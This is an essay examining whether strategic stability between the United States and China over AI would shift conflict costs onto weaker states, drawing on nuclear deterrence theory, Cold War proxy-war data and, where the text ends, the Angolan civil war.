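# Who bears the costs when great powers reach stability over AI

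## What the claim says and how to test it

Strategic stability is a relationship in which neither of two rivals expects to gain by attacking first or racing to build more weapons. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and early 1960s in response to the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union. Governments and scholars have since applied it to other rivalries, including, lately, the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them treat stability as a goal because a war between great powers could be catastrophic. But according to an older argument, rivals who dare not fight each other pursue their conflict in other countries instead, so weaker states bear part of the burden of the great powers' peace. In the case of AI, the worry is that a stable relationship between Washington and Beijing would push AI-enabled fighting, surveillance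 technology and weapons testing onto states that had no say in the arrangement.

### Stability, deterrence and détente

In *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, Masahiro Kurita divides the concept into two parts, as most nuclear specialists do. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first, even when tension is high. Arms-race stability means that neither side is trying to gain superiority by building up its arms.

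Crisis stability can fail even between two states that both want peace. Suppose each side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground. Whoever fires first then gains a large advantage, and each government knows that the other knows this. If war begins to look likely, even a peaceful government may decide to attack because it expects to be hit first otherwise. The remedy is for both sides to have a second-strike capability, a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, so that neither gains anything by firing first.

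Oddly, this means a state can be safer when its enemy's weapons are safe too. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (edited by Colby and Gerson, 2013), the economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory, recalls Defense Secretary Robert McNamara making this point to the US Senate. McNamara was pleased that the Soviets were making their forces harder to destroy, since they would have no reason to consider an attack unless they felt vulnerable to one.

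Arms races cause trouble more slowly. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* gives the example of the dreadnought, the battleship that Britain introduced in the 1900s. The ship set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War.

Governments often use "strategic stability" far more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) criticised them for invoking the term without defining it, and noted that in its broadest sense it means a world or region in which states get along. That sense can't be used to test the claim, because it counts harm to weaker states as instability and so makes the claim false by definition. Under the narrow sense, the claim could be true or false. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that the narrow sense also applies beyond nuclear weapons, but adds that a stable relationship can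 still end in a war that one side deliberately chooses.

Rival powers can reach stability through deterrence or détente. Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a response that would do the actor more harm than the act is worth. Détente is a negotiated easing of tension between powers that remain rivals. Rivals often combine the two. Washington and Moscow still relied on deterrence when they agreed, in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), to seek arms agreements that would make their forces more survivable and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike.

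The United States and China lead in AI because the most advanced systems need AI companies, data centres and chip plants on a scale that few states can reach. For that reason, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) judged the United States and its allies "uniquely placed" to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, though it said China might be able to compete. It also gave an example of instability over AI. If a rival believed that an American project would one day cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent, it might attack the data centres and chip plants before the work was finished. Stability over AI would mean that neither government saw a gain in such an attack, or in the race that might provoke it.

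In this claim, a weaker state is one that cannot deter the leading AI powers or set the terms on which they deal with each other. A populous country that is well armed against its neighbours can still be weak in this sense.

### The claim, step by step

Spelled out, the claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Stability lowers the risk of direct war between the United States and China.
2. Their rivalry continues.
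3. The rivals move it to places where escalation is unlikely.
4. AI makes it cheaper to do so.
5. Weaker states therefore lose more than they otherwise would.

Cost shifting, the harm in the fifth line, is harm to weaker states that would have been smaller without stability between the great powers. It could happen through proxy war, in which an outside power pursues its aims by arming, funding or directing a local side. It could also happen through the sale of surveillance systems or the testing of new weapons on someone else's territory. Only some of these weapons are AI-enabled, meaning that software does part of the work of finding, choosing or tracking targets. A drone that a person steers throughout is not AI-enabled.

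The second premise is more secure than the first. It is nearly true by definition, since rivals in a détente are still rivals. The first is plausible but easy to overstate. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Robert Jervis found it hard to name any war so accidental that both sides, right after it began, would have preferred to return to peace. He argued that states mostly fight over political aims, and that removing the temptation to strike first does not change those aims. So stability may remove one cause of war but leave the more common ones in place.

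The fourth premise has the least support. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies suggests that these technologies are useful in war below the nuclear threshold, but warns that it is too early to tell. Useful weapons may still be expensive, so evidence on price has to come from particular wars and sales.

Most of the argument hangs on the third premise, and for that one there is a theory.

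### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance makes lower levels of violence less stable. In Kurita's account of the reasoning, neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it. Using strategic nuclear weapons would then be suicidal whatever the provocation, so a threat to use them in response to a limited attack stops being believable. Both sides, in Snyder's words, become "less inhibited about initiating conventional war". Later writers, not Snyder, named this the "stability–instability paradox", and Jervis was using the term, with credit to Snyder, in the 1980s. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) argue that conventional conflict becomes more likely as the nuclear balance becomes more stable, and they report statistical support for this.

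Snyder had Europe in mind. The Soviet bloc was thought to have the stronger conventional army, and Western Europe relied on an American nuclear threat to hold it back. If Soviet missiles could now destroy American cities, Washington might no longer carry out that threat to defend West Germany.

Snyder did not extend this argument to cases like a civil war in Africa or a surveillance contract in Asia. Kurita points out that the argument covered nuclear and conventional forces, and that Snyder put interference in the politics of Third World countries under a separate heading, the "balance of persuasion". Others did extend it. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), reports, without adopting it, some observers' view that the nuclear stalemate was to blame for Soviet moves in Africa. They thought Moscow could send military aid, surrogate troops and even its own forces into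 new areas under the stalemate's protection. Anyone who cites Snyder as authority for cost shifting onto weaker states is therefore extending his argument beyond the cases he applied it to.

Schelling and Morton Halperin had come closer to the claim in 1961. They wrote that if fear of a spiral into total war helps to prevent local wars, then agreements that make the spiral less likely may make local wars more likely. They added that this could be "a reasonable price for greater insurance" against the larger war. Jervis quotes them in a footnote to his 1991 article. The passage contains the claim's whole mechanism but doesn't identify who would suffer in the local wars, which would seldom be fought on American or Soviet territory.

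Schelling also supplied the best-known reply to the paradox, which assumes that leaders can fight a small war without risking a large one. They can't, because once shooting starts, orders go astray, officers act on their own, and nobody can be sure where it will end. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Jervis illustrates it with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba convinced President Kennedy that the danger could not be allowed to continue. A local Soviet officer had ordered it against Moscow's wishes. A limited war thus always carries some risk of growing, and that risk deters leaders from starting one. The record in Europe fits this reply better than it fits the paradox, because the conventional invasion that the West feared never came. But this is weak evidence, since historians dispute whether Moscow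 ever wanted to invade.

Jervis concedes that Schelling's reply has a limit. If leaders came to think of confrontations as safe, they would feel freer to start them, and too much stability could "make the world safe for coercion and violence". He doubted that arms control would ever succeed that well, but he was writing about crises between the superpowers, where the residual risk is large. In a country that neither power would go to war over, that risk could be very small, and Schelling's reply would be much weaker.

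Many scholars have used the paradox to explain why Pakistan, the weaker side in conventional forces, supported insurgents against India once both countries had nuclear weapons. S. Paul Kapur objected that Snyder's logic implies the opposite. If nuclear escalation were really unlikely, India could respond with its larger army, and Pakistan would have to hold back. In Kapur's account, Pakistan is protected by a serious danger that a conventional war would turn nuclear. "Nuclear weapons encourage small wars" is therefore too vague to test, because it doesn't specify whether the cause is the risk of escalation or the absence of that risk. The claim about AI requires Snyder's version, in which outside powers step in because they expect no escalation.

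### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows what has to be true for the mechanism to work. All the numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters. A great power is deciding whether to intervene in a weaker state. It goes in if what it stands to gain, the stake, exceeds its own costs plus the chance of escalation multiplied by the loss from all-out war:

stake > own cost + (chance of escalation × loss from all-out war)

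Suppose the stake is 10, the power's own cost is 3 and the loss from all-out war is 1,000. If the chance of escalation is 2%, the right-hand side is 3 + 20 = 23, so the power stays out. If a more stable relationship between the great powers lowers that chance to 0.2%, the right-hand side falls to 3 + 2 = 5, so the power goes in. The tipping point is a chance of 0.7%, where the expected loss from war is 7, equal to the difference between the stake and the power's own cost. If stability also makes the contest matter less and cuts the stake to 4, the right-hand side is still 5, so the power stays out again.

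| Situation (invented numbers) | Stake | Own cost | Chance of escalation | Loss from all-out war | Own cost plus risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable rivalry | 10 | 3 | 2% | 1,000 | 23 | Stays out |
| Escalation becomes unlikely | 10 | 3 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 5 | Goes in |
| Détente also lowers the stake | 4 | 3 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 5 | Stays out |
| AI then lowers the power's own cost | 4 | 1 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 3 | Goes in |
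| Escalation is unlikely but far more destructive | 10 | 3 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 23 | Stays out |

None of these sums includes the harm to the weaker state, so the great power's decision is the same whether that harm is 5 or 5,000. A government might care about the people affected or fear a wave of refugees, and some of the harm would then count toward its stake or its costs, but the logic of stability doesn't require this.

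The Hungarian uprising of 1956 is a real example of the first row. The West did not intervene when the Soviet Union crushed it. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, explains that the Soviets were strong enough, and likely enough to react with force, to make Hungary seem "not worth the risk". But "stays out" is not necessarily good news for the weaker state, because the fear of escalation that kept the West out also left the Hungarians to face the Soviet Union alone.

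The fourth row shows the effect of the AI premise. When escalation is a real danger, cheaper means of intervention hardly matter. In the first row, cutting the power's own cost from 3 to 1 only lowers the total from 23 to 21. Once the danger has shrunk, the power's own cost is most of what restrains it, and a cheap drone or targeting system can undo what détente achieved. If the fourth premise is right, AI should therefore do the most damage where the great powers do not expect to collide.

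The last row gives Schelling's side of the dispute. Deterrence makes all-out war more terrible as well as less likely. If the loss from war grows tenfold while the chance of war falls to a tenth, the two changes cancel and the power is as cautious as before. Snyder and Schelling can agree on the formula and still disagree about whether the chance falls faster than the loss rises.

Deterrence and détente can thus have opposite effects on weaker states. Deterrence changes the danger of escalation but not the stake, so the rivals still want what they wanted before and may feel safer pursuing it. Détente can lower the stake, but it doesn't have to. A hotline or a code of conduct for naval encounters reduces the chance of escalation without settling any quarrel, so the powers stay in the second row. This distinction is relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime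 in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and to the US–China agreements of 2026, whose content matters more than the fact that they were signed.

The example treats the stake as fixed, which tends to understate the danger, because the stake often depends on the rival. In a competitive intervention, where outside powers support opposite sides of the same civil war, each power's entry gives the other more reason to intervene.

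### Three questions for every case

*Were the great powers stable?* The absence of war doesn't show that they were, because two rivals may just have been lucky. The test is whether they had crisis stability, meaning that neither saw a gain in attacking first, and arms-race stability, meaning that neither was racing for superiority. Rivals can have one without the other. By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had gone a quarter of a century without a severe crisis, yet Kurita notes that neither had fully accepted its own vulnerability and that both kept building weapons to escape it. They had considerable crisis stability but little arms-race stability. Dates also matter, because a harm that began before the relationship became stable cannot be a result of that stability.

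*Did weaker states lose more than they would have otherwise?* Suffering under a stable great-power relationship is easy to find but proves little by itself. Critics of the paradox point out that Pakistan was waging low-level conflict against India long before it had nuclear weapons, so attributing an increase in violence to those weapons requires a baseline. Kurita makes a related point about Snyder's argument, that stability can release only the aggression that the fear of nuclear war was holding back. The answer also depends on the choice of baseline. Without stability, the great powers might have stayed tense and careful, as in the first row of the table, and weaker states might have been better off. Or the great powers might have gone to war, which could have left weaker states worse off.

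The claim is that stability caused the harm, but rivalry, local demand or profit could also have caused it, and each would leave different evidence. If rivalry is the cause, the harm should rise and fall with hostility between the great powers, regardless of how much they fear escalation. If stability is the cause, the harm should grow when their fear of escalation fades, even if hostility stays constant, and it should be concentrated in places where they do not expect to confront each other. Local demand is the more likely explanation where a government or a rebel army sought out weapons and would have found another seller. Profit is more likely where a company also sells the same product to customers who are irrelevant to the great powers' rivalry. The best evidence for stability is a record of leaders reasoning that they could act because the risk of a wider war was low, but such records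 usually become public decades later, if at all.

Even the peace may have had other causes. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to it, because modern societies had already learned from two world wars how destructive a third would be. Jervis disagreed, arguing that nuclear destruction would be greater, faster and shared by both sides. But if Mueller was even partly right, the proxy wars of those decades cannot simply be blamed on the nuclear balance.

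## Cold War proxy wars: deaths, duration and statistical tests

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than four decades without fighting each other directly. In that time they armed governments and rebels across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and millions of people died in the wars there. If stability between great powers shifts violence to weaker states, the effect should be easiest to find in the Cold War. Scholars have counted the dead, compared the lengths of civil wars and run regressions on nearly every pair of states in the world, but they disagree, largely because they have measured different things.

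### How many people died, and where

The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin wrote *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018) partly to answer scholars who call the Cold War the "long peace". According to New Rambler Review's *The Book of the Dead*, Chamberlin estimates that twenty million people, most of them civilians, died in international conflicts and civil wars in the 45 years after the Second World War. Most died in a belt of Asia running from Korea through China, Indochina and Afghanistan to Lebanon. NDU Press (2019) reports the book's figure for this belt as fourteen million, or seven in ten deaths, which leaves six million for the rest of the world, including Africa and Latin America.

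These are round numbers, and Chamberlin's own total has changed. In a talk also called *The Cold War's Killing Fields*, Chamberlin (2015) spoke of about 15 million dead.

The political scientists Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch (2005) complain in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* that writers on war mix up three quantities. War deaths include everyone who dies because of a war, whether from bullets, hunger or disease. Battle deaths, which Lacina and Gleditsch's dataset records, are narrower and include only soldiers and civilians killed in combat. Combatant deaths include only fighters.

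The siege of Changchun shows how much counts of war deaths and battle deaths can differ. In 1948 Chinese Communist forces surrounded the Nationalist-held city and starved it. The Nation's *In the Cold War's Bloodlands* puts the dead at between 120,000 and 200,000. A count of war deaths includes all of them, but a count of battle deaths omits those who starved. The same goes for the Indonesian army's massacres of suspected communists in 1965–66, most of whose victims were not fighting. Chamberlin's total is therefore bound to be much higher than a battle-death total for the same years, and the gap does not reflect an error in either.

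Chamberlin's broad count better measures the burden on weaker states, because deaths from starvation in a siege are as much a part of that burden as deaths from shelling. Battle deaths are better for tracking trends, because the researchers apply the same rule to every war. Even so, *Battle Deaths Data*, the dataset's project page, describes a long argument with critics who think war has killed about three times more people than earlier estimates suggested.

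The trend in battle deaths fits poorly with the claim. Lacina and Gleditsch found that battle deaths worldwide fell over most of the period from 1946 to 2002, mainly because there was less fighting between states and in "internationalised" civil wars, where foreign troops take part. Those civil wars are close to what the claim is about. The superpowers' relationship became more stable over the same decades, so battle deaths should have risen if stability were the main thing pushing violence into other countries. But the data begin with the Chinese civil war and Korea, and almost any later level of deaths would look like a decline after two wars of that size.

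### Deaths that came too early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but probably had no retaliatory force that could survive an American first strike until the 1960s, so the superpowers' relationship was not stable before then. The Chinese civil war ended in 1949, and the Korean War lasted from 1950 to 1953. Stability therefore can't explain either war, though the superpowers' rivalry can partly explain both. Chamberlin sorts the killing into three waves, and both wars belong to the first, which Library Journal's *The Cold War's Killing Fields* places in East Asia from 1945.

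The Korean War and the last years of the Chinese civil war together account for roughly 4 to 5.5 million deaths, or 20% to 28% of Chamberlin's twenty million. The Nation gives 2 to 2.5 million killed on all sides in those years of the Chinese civil war. Estimates for Korea vary widely, but two to three million, including civilians, is a common range. That leaves at most 72% to 80% of the deaths for later wars. The true share is lower because other early wars, such as the one France lost in Indochina in 1954, also have to be subtracted.

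Most of the deaths therefore happened late enough for nuclear stability to have played a part, but timing alone is weak evidence that it did. Iran and Iraq fought from 1980 to 1988 over their own disputes, and the Pakistani army's killings in what became Bangladesh in 1971 grew out of a crisis inside Pakistan. The deaths in China and Korea also show that revolution and great-power rivalry could kill millions without nuclear stability, so there is no reason to assume that the later decades would otherwise have been peaceful.

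### Do nuclear-armed pairs fight more?

Political scientists have tried to get a clearer answer by comparing pairs of states, which they call dyads. Each observation is usually one pair in one year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999 or Tanzania and Turkey in 1999. Researchers record how many of the two states have nuclear weapons and whether they clashed, then use regression to estimate how much the weapons change the odds of a clash.

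In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) ran such a regression on every pair of states. When only one side had nuclear weapons, militarised disputes and wars were both more likely. When both sides had them, war was far less likely, but they took more risks in minor disputes. This looked like good evidence for the stability–instability paradox.

The political scientists Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the analysis. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they point out that the earlier work estimated pairs of nuclear states to be some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Their earlier piece, *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (2013), attributes that estimate to a computational error.

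History provides far too few observations to show that war is millions of times rarer between two nuclear-armed states. Between 1954 and 2010 there were 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons, with a combined total of only 1,115 pair-years. If such pairs went to war once in every 400 pair-years on average, we would expect about three wars over the whole period, but there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none. Regressions tend to produce such extreme figures when one group contains no events, because the estimate keeps moving toward zero until the software stops iterating.

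Bell and Miller analyzed data for 1945–2000 with methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs, either in wars or in low-level clashes. One reason is that they controlled for earlier conflict. States often build nuclear weapons because they already have a dangerous enemy, so an analysis that ignores the old hostility will wrongly attribute its effects to the weapons. Their result doesn't prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, because with so few nuclear pairs, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

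Bell and Miller did find that pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons were more prone to low-level conflict, though not to war. They argue that a state's interests expand once it has nuclear weapons, which draws it into more disputes. They reject the idea that it relies on the weapons for protection while attacking stronger neighbours. This is their most relevant finding for weaker states, but it isn't cost shifting, because a nuclear state whose interests expand would quarrel with its non-nuclear neighbours whether or not it had a stable relationship with another nuclear power. The finding may also not be robust. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, reran the analysis and found that the evidence for aggression by nuclear states depended heavily on including every pair of states in the world.

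In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) also object mainly to the inclusion of every pair. On their conflict scale of 0 to 6, pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01, pairs with one nuclear state 0.04 and pairs with two 0.25. A few rivalries produce most of that last figure, which at first looks like strong support for the paradox. By a calculation from the paper's averages, five pairs account for about 85% of all the conflict among nuclear states: India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Soviet Union, US–Pakistan and Soviet Union–China. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, and many of these, like Britain and France, are allies. The great majority of non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about, so a regression that uses every pair compares them with a few bitter rivalries.

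Their alternative is a method called synthetic control. For India and Pakistan, it works like this:

1. Choose a couple of dozen pairs with a similar record of conflict before 1990, the year in which they date Pakistan's nuclear capability. None may include India or Pakistan, and none may have two nuclear states.
2. Give each pair a weight, so that the weighted blend follows the India–Pakistan record before 1990 as closely as possible.
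3. Follow the blend after 1990. It stands in for an India and Pakistan that never both went nuclear.
4. Compare it with what happened. The gap is the estimated effect of the weapons.

Of the three pairs tested, only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, fighting more than the blend they were compared with. China and India, who became a nuclear pair in 1988, did not. Neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006, though the data for that pair cover only a few years. The method can't test the United States and the Soviet Union because both already had the bomb when the data start in 1954. Bailo and Goldsmith also looked at that pair's conflict record over a longer period. Conflict rose right after 1945, showed no clear further jump once the Soviets had the bomb in 1949, and eventually fell a long way. So this pair, which inspired the theory, doesn't obviously follow it, at least in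 direct clashes.

All these tests use possession of nuclear weapons as the measure of stability, but two nuclear states may each fear a disarming first strike. Studies that measure the nuclear relationship itself tend to support the paradox. The statistical support that Kroenig and Trager report comes from scoring nuclear-armed pairs by how strong the incentive to strike first was. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* compares nuclear pairs from 1950 to 2001 by how far each state could threaten the other's existence. That ability made states readier to use force, especially under the conditions that the paradox describes, but it did not deter attacks. The failure to deter is a concern for anyone using this study to support the claim about AI, because that claim also assumes that stability keeps the great powers from attacking each other.

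### Counting indirect wars

A more basic problem with using any of this work to test the claim is that it counts clashes between the two nuclear states themselves. When the United States armed Afghan rebels against Soviet troops, Afghans suffered enormous harm, but a dataset of American–Soviet clashes would barely record it. Bailo and Goldsmith (2022) stress in *Ignore the Paradox* that the paradox is primarily a theory about conventional conflict between nuclear powers, so their evidence against it leaves the question of proxy wars open.

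In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) say they think earlier results were mixed because scholars had overlooked indirect conflict, so they added a measure of it to the existing data. They found that pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. They discuss what this means for competition between the United States and China in *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a 2026 Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast.

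This is the best statistical evidence for the claim so far, because it measures roughly the right thing. But several nuclear states are also rich and have global interests, foreign bases and an arms industry, so they would probably back opposite sides in other people's wars even without nuclear weapons. Great powers did this before nuclear weapons existed. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, Germany and Italy backed one side and the Soviet Union backed the other. A higher rate of indirect conflict among nuclear pairs could mean either that they join more wars that locals have started or that they start more wars themselves, which would be far worse for the people living there.

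Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* explicitly extends the paradox to wars involving non-nuclear states, arguing that deterrence between nuclear allies behind the scenes makes these wars easier to fight. Park illustrates this with conflicts from 2025, but fighting occurred in all of these cases. Testing the argument would also require cases where nuclear patrons faced each other and their clients stayed at peace.

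### Why proxy wars last

In a competitive intervention, rival powers back opposing sides in a war. Each patron wants its client to win but also wants to avoid a clash with the other patron. The political scientist Noel Anderson (2016), in *Competitive intervention and its consequences for civil wars*, concludes that "not losing" often matters more to such patrons than "winning". Each patron therefore sends its client enough weapons and money to avoid defeat, but withholds help that might bring victory, because a client close to winning could provoke the rival patron into drastic action. The war continues because each patron increases its aid whenever its client weakens.

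We can adapt the formula from the worked example to show this. The numbers are again invented, and the loss from all-out war is still 1,000.

| Relationship between patrons | What the patron sends | Gain | Own cost | Chance of escalation | Expected loss from escalation | Gain minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Enough to survive | 6 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Tense | Enough to win | 10 | 3 | 1% | 10 | −3 |
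| Calmer | Enough to survive | 6 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Calmer | Enough to win | 10 | 3 | 0.2% | 2 | 5 |

When relations between the patrons are tense, each does best by keeping its client from being defeated. If the chance of escalation falls by 80%, trying to win becomes slightly better. The war may end sooner if only one patron switches, but if both do, the stalemate returns with heavier weapons on both sides.

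Anderson's mechanism is therefore nearly the reverse of Snyder's. In Snyder's account, powers act because they expect no escalation. Anderson argues that they fear escalation and hold back, which prolongs the war. Both can be true of the same war, since patrons may enter it confident that it won't escalate and later become too afraid of escalation to finish it. But the two mechanisms imply different effects when tension eases.

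Anderson's book *Wars Without End* (2025) has data on foreign support in civil wars from 1946 to 2009, counting troops, weapons, money, intelligence, supplies and access to territory. Lacina, known for the battle-death data, discusses the findings in a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*. About three-quarters of civil conflicts attracted some kind of foreign military help. During the Cold War, about 40% had rival foreign states helping opposite sides, including 11% where the United States and the Soviet Union both gave military aid. After 1990 the share with rival backers fell to 20%. In both periods, wars with rival backers lasted longer than others.

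The link between rival patrons and long wars continued after 1990. This makes the link look more general, but it also shows that it doesn't require a nuclear standoff between superpowers. In most competitive interventions, even during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow were not both arming the combatants. Involvement by neighbours and regional powers was often enough to make an intervention competitive.

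Lacina raises several doubts about the theory. Anderson's detailed cases are Angola and Afghanistan, with Syria as a shorter one, and in all three the danger of escalation depends on tension between Washington and Moscow. Anderson also treats that danger as roughly constant. Lacina would prefer to compare wars where the danger differs, to check whether patrons hold back more when it is greater. The claim about stability needs this comparison, which is missing.

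Another objection is that foreign aid may simply prolong wars, whether or not a rival backs the other side. If fear of a rival is what stops patrons from winning, a patron with no rival should win quickly, and wars with only one foreign patron should be the shortest. Anderson's own results suggest that wars with no foreign help end soonest, although the difference is too small to be statistically significant.

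Lacina's most serious doubt is about selection. Some civil wars would be long whatever outsiders did, for example because neither army can control the countryside, and the same conditions may attract foreign patrons early on. Patrons would then seem to be the cause of long wars, when their involvement was partly a result of the conditions that made those wars long. Anderson checks whether states join wars that have already dragged on, but this doesn't rule out selection, and Lacina doubts that statistics alone could.

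Following the same war through a change in foreign support avoids some of this. In *Civil War Termination* (2013), James Fearon and David Laitin traced how 30 randomly chosen civil wars ended. They found fairly strong support for the idea that civil wars commonly end when a change in foreign intervention shifts the military balance. In a working paper, Han reports that a settlement becomes less likely as more pairs of states support opposite sides of a war, especially when the two states in a pair are themselves rivals.

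Longer wars also mean more wars at any one time. If two civil wars start every year, twenty will be going on at once if they last ten years on average, and thirty if they last fifteen. This may partly explain why nearly one state in three had a civil war in 1992, compared with about one in six in a typical year since 2000 (Fearon 2017). The Conflict Research Society (2026), which gave Anderson's book its annual prize, reports that Anderson credits the decline of competitive intervention with helping to shorten civil wars and reduce their number.

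### When superpower support ended

The end of the Cold War was the nearest thing to an experiment, because the superpowers stopped funding proxy wars within a few years. In *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, Kalyvas and Balcells (2010) classified 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004 by the weapons each side used in the first year. In a conventional civil war, both sides have heavy weapons such as artillery and armoured vehicles. In an irregular war, only the government has them, and the rebels fight as guerrillas with light weapons. In a "symmetric nonconventional" war, neither side has heavy weapons.

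| Type of civil war | Began 1944–90 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Symmetric nonconventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |
| Total | 101 | 46 |

The share of new civil wars fought as guerrilla wars fell from two-thirds to about a quarter after the Cold War, and the drop remained when Kalyvas and Balcells controlled for income, terrain and ethnic conflict. They argue that the Cold War had strengthened both governments and rebels, but rebels more. The Soviet Union and its allies armed and trained rebels, who took their cause from Marxism and their methods from the writings of Mao and Che Guevara. This allowed groups otherwise too weak to start a war to sustain one for years. The shift also bears on Anderson's question, because guerrilla wars last longer than other kinds.

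The outcomes of the guerrilla wars still under way when foreign funding stopped are more informative than the averages. Kalyvas and Balcells judge that the wars in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique ended as a direct result. In Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia, the fighting continued in another form. Marxist rebels in Peru, Colombia and Cambodia, who had relied mainly on their own resources, fought on. Foreign support was therefore sustaining some of these wars, but by no means all.

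New civil wars kept breaking out after the Cold War. Dividing the totals in the table by the number of years gives about 2.1 new wars a year up to 1990 and about 3.3 a year from 1991 to 2004. The later figure includes a burst of wars around the Soviet and Yugoslav collapses, and there were more states in which a civil war could start. Kalyvas and Balcells reran a standard model that accounts for such differences between countries and found, as earlier researchers had, that the end of the Cold War had no effect on how likely civil war was to break out. The superpowers' departure also hurt some weaker states. In sub-Saharan Africa, governments that had depended on foreign aid could no longer deter even badly organised rebels, and wars between poorly armed militias multiplied.

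This evidence tests the effects of rivalry more than those of stability. The superpowers' hostility, their subsidies and much of their fear of each other all ended around 1990. If wars ended because the subsidies stopped, the superpowers' rivalry had been sustaining them, but that doesn't show that the superpowers funded these wars because a nuclear balance had made it safe to do so.

There is therefore little evidence that stability started wars. The largest early wars came before stability, civil wars did not become less likely to break out when the superpowers' contest ended, and Atwell and Logan's result doesn't distinguish starting a war from joining one. There is better evidence that stability prolonged wars, but only for a modified version of that claim. Rival patrons probably did lengthen many civil wars, and they probably withheld decisive help partly because they feared a superpower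 clash, which would make the long wars partly a consequence of deterrence. The effect of détente is harder to judge, because lowering the danger of escalation could shorten a war by letting one patron give its side enough help to win, or make it bloodier by letting both patrons send more.

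## Angola, 1975–2002: war during and after détente

Angola's civil war is a good case for judging the effect of détente because it continued while relations between the superpowers collapsed and then improved again. It began in 1975, about three years into détente between Washington and Moscow, and grew during the renewed hostility of the early 1980s. Foreign armies left as the Cold War was ending, but Angolans went on fighting each other until 2002.

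### What the superpowers had promised

On 29 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a declaration of twelve principles for relations between their countries. They agreed that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with their aim of avoiding confrontation and nuclear war. They also accepted a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would raise international tension, and said they would promote conditions in which no country suffered outside interference in its internal affairs. Their better relations, they said, would not harm the interests of third countries ("The World and Japan" Database, *Basic Principles of Relations*, 1972).

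If both governments had kept these promises, they would have shifted few costs onto weaker states. But the declaration did not define an "advantage", list any forbidden acts or provide a way to settle complaints. The Soviets had drafted it, and the Americans accepted it almost unchanged. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that the declaration "papered over" the conflicting interests at the centre of the rivalry.

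The Soviet government held that the principles applied only to relations between states, and that arming a colony's independence movement therefore broke no promise. Daniel Papp, in *Angola, National Liberation, and the Soviet Union* (1978), found that Soviet writers even expected détente to help such movements, because it would keep Western governments "from openly using force against the emergent states". Brezhnev told the Communist Party congress in February 1976 that détente could not alter the laws of class struggle. He also called non-interference in other states' affairs an essential condition of détente, but Papers Past's *Brezhnev in buoyant mood* records that he blamed South Africa and "imperialist forces" for the intervention in Angola.

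Washington read the principles more broadly, at least when judging Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger complained to the Kremlin that its conduct in Angola had broken the understanding on unilateral advantage, even though the United States was secretly funding the other side in the war. Neither superpower thought it had agreed to stop competing in Africa. Robb (2024) notes in *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year* that Nixon and Kissinger valued détente mainly as a way to preserve American primacy.

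### How the war drew in outsiders

On 25 April 1974 army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Portugal, and the new government soon decided to give up its African colonies. In Angola, three nationalist movements had been fighting the Portuguese:

- The MPLA (Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola) was Marxist. Its leader was Agostinho Neto, and its support came from the cities, especially the capital, Luanda, and from the Mbundu people.
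- The FNLA (National Front for the Liberation of Angola), under Holden Roberto, drew on the Bakongo people of the north, many of whom lived across the border in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo.
- UNITA (National Union for the Total Independence of Angola), under Jonas Savimbi, relied on the Ovimbundu of the central highlands. According to SAIIA's *The Angolan Conflict Internal and International Aspects* (2023), they made up about a third of the population.

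Outsiders had been involved on a small scale since the 1960s. Papp reports that the CIA paid Roberto $10,000 to $20,000 a year in that decade and that the Soviet Union gave the MPLA comparable help. But Moscow stopped sending the MPLA weapons just before the coup in Lisbon and resumed only in October or November 1974.

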